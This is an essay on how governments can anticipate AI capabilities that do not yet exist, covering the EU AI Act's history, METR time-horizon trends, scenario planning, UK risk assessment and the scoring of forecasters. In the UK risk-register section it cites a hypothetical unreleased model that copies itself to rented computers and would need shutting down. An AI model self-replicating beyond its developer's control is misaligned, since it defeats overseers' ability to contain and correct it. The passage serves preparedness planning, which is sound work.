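# Anticipating AI capabilities that do not yet exist: foresight in policy and the limits of company forecasts

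## What it means to anticipate AI that has not been built

Anticipating AI capabilities means preparing laws, institutions and emergency plans for AI systems that nobody has built yet. It draws on technology forecasting and on foresight, in which officials study several possible futures before choosing a policy. Governments need it because major laws take years to write and bring into force, while the most capable AI systems change within months. The companies that train those systems know the most about what is coming, but they have commercial and legal reasons to disclose only part of it.

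### The gap in the 2021 AI Act proposal

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act that sorted AI systems by what people use them for. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, imposed strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, and placed few or no requirements on most others. A system counted as high-risk if it was part of certain regulated products, or if its use appeared on a list covering eight areas, including employment and law enforcement.

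The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* describes the draft as "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices", and the draft included ways to keep it up to date. Article 7 let the Commission add a high-risk use to the list without a new law if the use fell within one of the eight areas and was at least as risky as those already listed. Article 4 allowed similar updates to the list of techniques that counted as AI.

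Neither power helped with a model that has no particular use. A large language model can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, and its developer need not intend any of these uses. Under the draft, a firm that built such a model into recruitment software would have had duties for the software, but the company that trained the model would have had none for the model itself. *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), written for the European Parliament's research service, notes that the original proposal contained no specific provisions on general-purpose AI. The drafters missed a kind of model that was already public. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline by the think tank Open Future, quotes the company's announcement of a "general-purpose" interface that users could try on virtually any task in English.

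General-purpose models first entered the AI Act negotiations in November 2021, when the Slovenian presidency of the Council circulated a compromise text. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces part of that text, which left these models outside the law unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. The French presidency reversed this in 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the member states adopted their common position, without having changed its wording on general-purpose AI since September. According to the Council of the EU's *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some high-risk requirements would apply to these systems, but a later act would specify how. Talks with the Parliament had not yet begun.

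Even in February 2023, generative AI seemed marginal to some of the people in charge. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, said that it was "not going to be covered" in depth. By the end of April he and a small group of colleagues had written rules for it in 11 days, as Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023) recounts. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, trace how the final text came to define a general-purpose model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Duties for the developers of such models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. The high-risk rules, the core of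 the 2021 draft, will now start on 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Scholars of technology policy describe this difficulty in two ways, and *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) applies both to AI. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's risks are hard to foresee until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to regulate. The pacing problem is that laws take years to make, and innovation continues in the meantime. The Commission also had a respectable reason for its approach, because writing rules about uses and effects rather than particular techniques is the EU's standard way of keeping a law from becoming outdated. But here the approach relied on the untested assumption that every AI system has an intended purpose.

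### One question in four forms

As of December 2026, AI models work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model plans, runs programs and corrects its errors over many steps. The independent evaluator METR tracks this ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. It now finds the figure doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Language models also did most of the drafting for RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), with humans directing and checking the work.

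That RAND study suggests watching for when AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, because plans that assume slow progress would then need revision. There are several ways for an official to ask whether this will happen soon, and each calls for different work.

A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined event is by a given date, which someone can later score as right or wrong. An example is "There is an 80 per cent chance that by 31 December 2027 METR will report a time horizon of at least 80 hours for a public model." The 80 per cent is invented, but forecasters reach such numbers by ordinary reasoning. Eighty hours is two working weeks, and getting there from 27 hours takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little under six months at the recent pace. The forecaster then allows for the chance that the trend slows or that METR runs out of tasks hard enough to measure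 it. Defining the event this precisely makes the forecast narrower than the official's question, because a model that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks is some way from one that a ministry could trust with a project.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which planners use to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. One scenario might be set in 2028, when AI agents finish month-long software projects for the price of a train ticket. Two companies control the best agents and keep them for their own use. Government departments learn of hundreds of flaws in old benefit and tax systems and have too few staff to repair them. Without estimating how probable this is, planners can ask who would do the repairs under their plan. In a second scenario, progress might stall at tasks that take a few days, with cheap and unreliable agents in every office, and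 the same plan could fail for different reasons.

The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019) describes foresight as "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". To anticipate AI that has not been built, a government department would collect early signs of change, write several scenarios, test its software and security policies against each one and decide what to do this year. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, written for British civil servants, says the discussion during this process is often at least as valuable as the resulting documents.

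The OECD sharply distinguishes foresight from forecasting, which it describes as an attempt to predict a single correct future. That is a little unfair to forecasters, since a forecast that gives one outcome an 80 per cent probability still allows for others. But forecasts are limited as a guide to policy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change the odds. They recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios.

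Scenarios are necessary under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on how likely the outcomes are, or even on which outcomes are possible. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* identifies three things they may disagree about: how the system works, how likely the various outcomes are, and how to value them. All three apply to the software question. Experts can disagree about whether success on tidy test tasks carries over to messy projects, and therefore about when machines will write most software. They can also disagree about whether to hasten or delay that outcome. More data does not always settle these disagreements. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

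The wording of a question alone can shift forecasts by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. When forecasts are this uncertain, RAND recommends a policy that does acceptably across many possible futures over one that is best for the most likely future. Some aspects of AI are more predictable. For example, forecasters can project trends in computing power a few years ahead with some confidence, because they follow from hardware costs and investment.

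### From training to release

Officials also need to know when a model's abilities become known. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, first plans the model's size, data and computing power. In the first and usually largest phase, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch to reduce the error. The developer can't tell from the falling error which tasks the model will be able to do, because the abilities emerge from the data instead of being programmed one by one. Gstrein and colleagues identify this emergence as a distinguishing feature of this kind of AI.

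Next, the developer turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

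Testing overlaps with all this. Staff run standard sets of problems, look for dangerous abilities and try to provoke bad behaviour, and they may let outsiders do the same. A poor result is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. For example, OpenAI warned in 2022 that ChatGPT could fail a question in one phrasing and answer it correctly after a slight rewording. After testing, the company may release the model or keep it as an internal model, which it uses itself but does not offer to the public.

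| Stage | What the developer learns | Who else learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Intended size, cost and date | Investors and suppliers, in part |
| Pretraining | How well the model predicts text | Few outsiders; for the most advanced models, EU law requires notice that development is under way |
| Further training and testing | Scores, dangerous abilities, some failures | Outside evaluators, if the company gives them access |
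| Internal use | Performance on the company's own work, including AI research | Almost nobody, unless a law or agreement requires a report |
| Release | What large numbers of people do with the model | Everyone |

Much can remain unknown even at the last stage. ChatGPT came from a series of models that finished training in early 2022, so OpenAI had most of a year with the underlying technology before the launch. According to a press account quoted by the programmer Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many users the service would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million within five days. OpenAI's staff misjudged the demand even though the company knew the model far better than any official in Brussels did.

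### Who knows what

Developers have the unreleased models, the training results and the plans for the next models. They can also see how much of their research AI systems already do, which Sarma and colleagues regard as the most telling sign of rapid gains to come. Companies may hesitate to measure this in a standard way or to share the results, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. Outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be far less reliable. But a developer's private evidence covers models that exist, so its staff still have to extrapolate to predict the generation after next, as outsiders do, though they have better data.

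Outside evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They can compare models from different companies and have less reason to flatter any of them. Their knowledge depends on the access they get, and leading tests often stop being useful within two years because the best models score close to full marks. Forecasters mostly work from public material such as computing trends, investment and test scores. They are often free of company interests, but few of their long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, so it is hard to judge which forecasters to trust.

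Governments usually know the least about the models, but they know more than anyone else about their own weak points, such as the state of a hospital network's software or how many months a bill takes to pass, which developers cannot see. Governments can also compel disclosure. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice on how to meet their duties. The Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, Help Net Security reports.

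### The order of the work

A government team first has to decide how far ahead to look, which is its planning horizon. (METR's time horizon measures task length instead.) The choice depends on how long the government's own measures take to work. A law that needs five years to have an effect has to suit the AI of five years from now, whereas a team can rewrite an emergency plan in a month. The team can then assess the outside forecasts that reach that far and identify the questions they leave open. Only the developers can answer some of those questions, so the team next has to obtain their information, by agreement or by law, and allow for what the developers have reason to leave out.

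The team builds a set of scenarios from the questions that remain open after that. The UK government has already published scenarios of this kind for AI. The team tests its plans against the scenarios in exercises and notes where the plans fail, then works out how to prepare for those failures. Some preparations are worth making at once because they help in most futures and do little harm in the rest. Others can wait for a trigger, which is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts an action or a review. Binding rules come last because they are the hardest to reverse, and because by then the team knows which of its assumptions are weak.

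Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expect AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level within one to four years. On that schedule, a team would have to draft emergency plans while it was still collecting forecasts, and correct the plans as evidence came in.

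## Deciding whether to plan for future systems, and how far ahead

A government team that plans for AI systems nobody has built will spend some money and staff time on things that never happen. If it plans only for existing systems, those systems may have changed by the time it finishes its rules. Officials make this trade-off even if they never discuss it, because every risk register covers some period and every bill takes time to pass.

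### The case for a long horizon

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the dilemma named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time a technology's harm is plain, firms have invested in it and other technologies depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. In the 1900s a British royal commission concluded that the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust and do something about it, but they could not have predicted the car's later effects confidently enough to justify controls on a new industry.

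Collingridge doubted that forecasting would ever be good enough to guide early action, though people often cite his dilemma as a reason to act early. He wanted governments to prefer decisions whose errors they could detect quickly and correct easily. In his view, the main use of looking ahead is to find out which choices will soon become hard to reverse.

Slow lawmaking makes planning for future systems more urgent. The EU needed more than five years to get from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. California took 23 months to get from its first safety bill for frontier models to binding duties. A state senator introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based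 Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). A reasonable middle estimate for a major law is 36 months.

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much AI can change in that period. METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the long-run average at about 210 days, or seven months. If a law takes L months to take effect and the time horizon doubles every D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the law takes effect. For a law that takes 36 months, that is about 1,000-fold at the current rate and about 35-fold at the long-run average.

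| Time from decision to effect | Growth if D is 3.6 months | Growth if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| 36 months | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |
| 60 months | 100,000-fold | 380-fold |

Growth of 35-fold would take the best public models from today's 27 hours to about 950, roughly half a year's work for one person, and growth of 1,000-fold would take them to nearly 14 years' work.

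This calculation illustrates the problem but is a poor forecast. The two rates differ by a factor of about two, but because growth is exponential, the results after 36 months differ by a factor of 29. The rate also changes. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, and the faster rate used here, 3.6 months, is about 110 days. Someone who applied the seven-month rate in March 2025, starting from one hour, would have expected about seven hours by November 2026. METR's figure for that month was nearly four times as high, although METR had added new and harder tasks in between. Progress could also slow unexpectedly.

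The measure would also become unusable long before the end of the calculation. When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it, they timed skilled people on the tasks, and nobody can do that for a task that takes 14 years.

A 1,000-fold longer time horizon does not make a model 1,000 times as useful or as dangerous. The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly ones that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not be general.

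At either rate, officials cannot assume that AI will stay much the same during the three years it takes to make a law.

### Unequal costs

Another argument for planning early is that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues at RAND describe this as a common argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If governments start in the 2020s and AGI does not arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities, monitoring and technical staff, all of which are useful anyway.

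Suppose that being unprepared would be 20 times as bad as preparing for something that never comes. Early preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of the event is above 1 in 21, or a little under 5 per cent. Two officials who put the chance at 10 and 60 per cent can therefore agree to prepare early. This conclusion depends on the ratio of 20, which is invented.

That dependence is the argument's weakness. As the RAND team point out, anyone can justify almost any precaution by assuming a large enough catastrophe. The harm from acting too early is also easy to underestimate, partly because nobody can count the research that people never started. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, restrictions on open models concentrate power in a few firms, and badly written rules can obstruct defensive uses of AI.

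So RAND accepts the asymmetry only in some areas. Its team thinks security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a way to test for dangerous capabilities before it is needed does far less harm than lacking one. They take the same view of forecasting infrastructure. They do not extend the argument to regulation in general, so a ministry that cites RAND in support of a licensing law would have to show separately that passing the law too early would do little harm.

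### How the UK's risk assessment treats the future

The UK government bases its emergency planning on the National Security Risk Assessment, an internal document with a public version called the National Risk Register. The assessment's time horizon has changed several times. It was first designed to extend to 20 years, according to the government's *Fact Sheet 2*, but by 2021 it covered two years.

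An earlier guide to the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains how officials applied the two-year limit. They generally wanted evidence that an event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For a deliberate attack, they could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had both the intent and the capability, and that the UK was vulnerable. They set other risks aside for later review, including those with too little evidence to assess. A danger from AI systems that do not exist yet would be unlikely to meet either standard, because there is no record from which to estimate its likelihood and no attacker can already have a capability that no model has.

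Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's civil contingencies secretariat, defended the two-year limit in evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. He argued that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a shorter period because its direction is less uncertain. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed and told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), sided with Vallance and concluded that a single two-year period for every risk would produce inaccurate assessments. Witnesses from the Alan Turing Institute also wanted officials to assess a risk's "velocity", or how quickly it can go from unlikely to likely.

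The Cabinet Office (2023) then extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks and removed chronic risks, which are slow and continuous, from the register. When a member of the Lords pressed a minister to look further ahead, she conceded that five years was still the main focus (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Mengesha and colleagues describe a general two-year limit as still in force, so their account is partly out of date.

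The larger complaint from Mengesha and colleagues still has merit. The government classes AI as a chronic risk and assesses it separately, although officials must show how it could worsen sudden events, such as cyber attacks. This arrangement suits gradual effects on jobs or public trust much better than it suits a sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Someone would have to detect it, take charge and have the legal power to shut it down.

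Giving the fastest-changing threats the shortest period makes the likelihood estimates more reliable, but it can leave too little time to prepare. If a defence takes three years to build, officials who wait until the threat is expected within two years will start too late.

Covid-19 is often the next example in this argument, but it fits imperfectly because the danger was well within the UK government's planning horizon and the mistake was in how officials described it. The government had ranked pandemic influenza among its highest-priority risks since 2010. In its 2017 register, it also listed new infectious diseases and rated both risks four out of five for likelihood over the next five years. But officials planned for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and up to 100 from a new infectious disease. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19.

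Hargreaves told the Lords that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. Mengesha and colleagues argue that plans built on that assumption made too little allowance for people who spread a disease without symptoms. Yet in 2016 officials had rehearsed their response to a large outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus like the one that causes COVID-19. That rehearsal, Exercise Alice, identified problems with quarantine, protective equipment and community testing. A separate influenza exercise that year, Cygnus, found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. One participant said there was a "lack of will" to act on the findings while Brexit took priority. In March 2020 the government stopped community testing because it lacked the capacity.

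The planners needed to prepare for more than one pandemic scenario and to act on what their exercises had found. Planning further ahead would not have fixed either problem. The 2026 register now includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", which might cause symptoms in half the population. Planners could describe AI emergencies in the same way, by what stops working and for how long, without guessing which model will cause them.

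### The objections to speculation

Some critics think governments should do much less planning for future AI systems, or none at all. The philosopher Seth Lazar collects their objections in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and then defends a cautious version of the practice.

The strongest moral objection to planning for powerful AI is that it repeats the claims of people who profit from them. On this view, a ministry that studies what will happen when machines do most office work has already accepted a company's sales pitch. The company gains credibility, investment and influence over the rules, even if the ministry's conclusions are gloomy. Critics made the same complaint about nanotechnology in the 2000s.

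Lazar replies that someone can work out what would follow if AI agents became reliable without claiming that they will. This is logically correct, but less convincing as a description of how institutions behave. In a 2007 critique of nanotechnology ethics, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann observed that writers tend to drop the "if". They introduce a technology as merely possible and, by the end of the sentence, treat its consequences as needing immediate attention. A ministry can do the same over several drafts of a strategy.

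Since 2025 the charge has weakened for publicly released models, because METR and other outsiders now measure their abilities directly, but it still holds for what happens inside the companies. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to a frontier developer and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Other outsiders must therefore take much of the case for those conclusions on trust, at least for now.

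A related objection is that speculation draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, and that speculators dwell on extinction while neglecting likelier futures. Lazar answers that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that concern about one problem may help or hinder concern about another. As an example of foresight helping with a present harm, he cites early warnings from researchers that machine learning could discriminate against minorities. Developers responded, and the damage was smaller than the warnings had suggested. It is plausible that the warnings helped, but hard to prove, since nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Whatever is true of public attention, the objection holds for staff time, which is fixed in a small government team. An analyst who spends March on superintelligence does not spend it on faulty benefit decisions.

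The objections about knowledge are harder to answer. Speculative writers often reason from what a technology can do to what society will become, which philosophers call technological determinism. Lazar lists several failed predictions: that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in filter bubbles, that targeted advertising would control people's behaviour, and that synthetic text would destroy democratic institutions. In each case, writers described something the technology could conceivably do but underestimated how differently people would use it.

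Lazar would have analysts study only plausible extensions of today's systems, operating in roughly today's institutions, and ask which features make particular harms or benefits more likely. He calls the limit of these extensions the "technological horizon". For example, AI agents will probably reach most people through large technology companies that already hold power over their users, so analysts can expect agents to concentrate that power further unless someone intervenes. Analysts can identify this pressure and where to act on it without predicting the final outcome. The method assumes that institutions stay fairly stable, and that assumption becomes weaker the further ahead analysts plan.

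Since 2025, expectations about AI capability have held up better than expectations about its effects on society. The length of checkable tasks that AI could complete grew faster than the old trend predicted. In early 2026, the RAND team still found no visible effect of AI on aggregate economic statistics, although AI had raised some workers' productivity. A ministry therefore has better grounds for planning around a capability than around a detailed prediction of how that capability will affect the country.

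### Resilience, and the case for waiting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base an alternative policy on that gap. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that new abilities spread through an economy only as fast as people and organisations can change, which takes decades for most important uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe as too poorly supported to guide policy. They prefer resilience, which means taking measures now that help society cope with developments it did not expect. They would strengthen software defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies' safeguards.

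This position is strong because it does not depend on the forecasts being wrong. Better software defences help whether dangerous AI arrives in 2028 or never. If the fears prove groundless, the country still has the defences, whereas a concentrated AI industry might be very hard to undo.

Lazar disputes the claim about speed, because companies that conduct or finance frontier research already supply software to every sector and can deliver a new model to billions of people in an update. By 2010, Facebook could take an advance in predicting ad clicks from a research conference to 700 million users within months. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that receiving a tool is different from reorganising a hospital around it, and economic statistics have so far supported their view. Their argument is weaker for security, because an attacker with a capable model need not wait for the rest of the economy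 to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues make this point about models that could help someone design a pathogen, though they grant that practical barriers still affect how much an attacker can do.

Resilience also takes time to build. A government that wants to replace vulnerable hospital software has to decide which systems to replace first and when the work must be finished, and both decisions require some idea of what future attackers could do. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice changes which measures a government should choose, but it doesn't settle how far ahead to look when choosing them.

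Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, comes to a similar policy from a different starting point. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he believed that governments could handle existing language models by adapting existing law. He thought very different systems might follow, most likely between 2029 and 2035, and might require new institutions. But nobody knew when they would come or what they would be like, so a law written for them would lock in its drafters' guesses. SB 1047, for example, would have written computing-power thresholds into California law, and in Ball's view they were obsolete before the governor vetoed the bill.

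Ball's own conduct is a useful test of waiting. He opposed SB 1047 partly because models could not yet reflect on their reasoning and correct it, and he publicly promised to change his mind if that changed. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Ball decided within weeks that it was the advance he had described, and a year later he supported SB 53. This honest procedure worked about as well as such a procedure can, but almost 16 months still passed between the release of o1 and the date SB 53 took effect.

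A reader of the essay pointed out that inaction also closes off options. Ball expected the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist. A government that waits for better evidence may no longer be able to pass the right policy once it knows what that is.

Ball's warning about fixing assumptions in law has held up, but his case for delay is weaker by his own measure. He said the models of 2025 fell short of the systems he worried about in two abilities: acting effectively over long periods and retaining what they learned from experience. Models that complete 27-hour tasks have made substantial progress on the first. But tasks with checkable answers are an easier test than pursuing a goal for months in a changing world, and Kapoor told reporters in November that the models' failures on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

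### A rule for choosing the horizon

For each decision, the shortest period worth examining is the lead time plus the time then needed to correct the measure, because a mistake lasts until the government can correct it. The figures below are illustrative, and each team should replace them with its own.

| Decision | Lead time | Time to correct it | Look ahead at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response plan | 1 month | 5 months | 6 months |
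| Team to test for dangerous capabilities | 18 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| New unemployment and retraining scheme | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| Law with a fixed technical threshold | 3 years | 3 years | 6 years |

Which futures within that period deserve the most weight then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Setting up the testing team too late is worse than setting it up too early, because an early team can do other useful work. The government should therefore assume that AI will advance quickly and start now. Passing the law too early may do as much harm as passing it too late, and the mistake will last. Such a law is worth writing only if it would work tolerably under both slow and fast progress.

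The unemployment scheme falls between these. Sarma and colleagues would have governments build the administrative machinery in advance, because that takes years, but would base the start of payments on observed job losses. Splitting a decision this way often helps, because the slow and harmless part can start at once and the costly part can wait for evidence.

If the required horizon is longer than analysts can sensibly describe, the team should shorten the measure's lead time or make the measure easier to correct, because a longer forecast would not help. Suppose a regulator could revise the law's technical threshold in six months, where parliament would need three years. The law would still take three years to pass, but the government would no longer have to guess in year one which threshold would be right in year six.

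## Weighing forecasts from outside the companies

Once a team has chosen its planning horizon, it can look up outside forecasts for those years, though their dates will seem to contradict one another. Sarma and colleagues reported that, as of early 2026, the latest large survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033, and updated models based on computing power pointed to about 2030. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because their methods address different questions.

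### Four ways to make a forecast

In an expert survey, researchers ask many specialists the same questions and combine the answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. For each event, a respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent, and it reflects what the field believed in autumn 2023. The respondents knew the technology well, but as Grace and colleagues point out, they may have had no particular skill at forecasting.

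In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions with exact rules for deciding the answer, and entrants score points for accuracy. In a prediction market, traders bet money instead. A contract might pay £1 if an event happens, so a price of 30p suggests traders put the chance at about 30 per cent. Tournaments and markets react to news faster than annual surveys do, but they only forecast whether events will satisfy a written rule. Sarma and colleagues suspect that tournaments and markets give earlier dates for AGI than surveys do because a rule that a website can check is usually easier to satisfy than a broad idea of general intelligence.

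Markets also work badly over long periods, because they tie up traders' money. Suppose a contract pays £1 in 14 years if an event happens, a trader thinks the event has a 50 per cent chance, and she could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. The contract is worth about 29p to her today (0.50 ÷ 1.04^14), and a bet against the event is worth the same. She has no reason to trade at any price between 29p and 71p, so the price could stay at 35p or 65p for years without her correcting it.

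To extrapolate a trend, an analyst plots past measurements on a scale where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, then extends the line. Such measurements include METR's time horizon and the computing power that developers use to train the largest models, which has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The extended line gives the future value of the measure if the causes of past growth continue, but it gives no warning of a breakthrough or a halt. A measure can also lose its meaning when test questions leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on a widely used multiple-choice test of expert knowledge 57 per cent of the time, so it may have seen the test in training.

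Forecasting models based on computing power add a theory of where the trend leads. In the best-known one, Biological Anchors (2020), Ajeya Cotra used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to work out how much a comparable AI might need in training. She then projected hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms to estimate when a developer could afford it. In simplified form, if training needs R times as much computation as today's largest run, and the amount a developer can afford grows g-fold a year, the wait is log R ÷ log g years.

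If R is 1,000, the wait is ten years when the affordable amount of computation doubles annually and just over four when it grows fivefold. If R is a million, the wait is 20 years or about nine. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude, so the choice of R alone can move the date by a decade. Cotra's original median forecast was about 2050. Her method estimates when a training run of a given size will first be affordable, and assumes that such a run would produce human-level AI.

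Tom Davidson extended this approach in 2023 by modeling how AI could speed up AI research. Under many of his assumptions, AI goes from slightly helping researchers to replacing them in only a few years. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated either model.

### Scoring forecasters

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened:

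B = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − oᵢ)² across a set of forecasts, where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose an adviser gave a 90 per cent chance to a new export ban on chips, 70 per cent to a model release by June and 20 per cent to a strike at a chip factory. Only the ban happened. Her score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.18. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, so she did somewhat better. Nearly all her penalty came from the model release.

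Under this formula, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the event is, so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. An adviser who correctly believes that the chance is 70 per cent, but says 100 per cent to sound decisive, can expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21.

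An office should compare Brier scores only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Anyone can get close to zero by giving a 1 per cent chance to a hundred things that almost never happen. Also, some publications use a version that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.

### How past forecasts turned out

The best test so far of outside forecasts about AI began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments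 as well as accuracy.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
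| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. But all four results followed from the rapid improvement of language models, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

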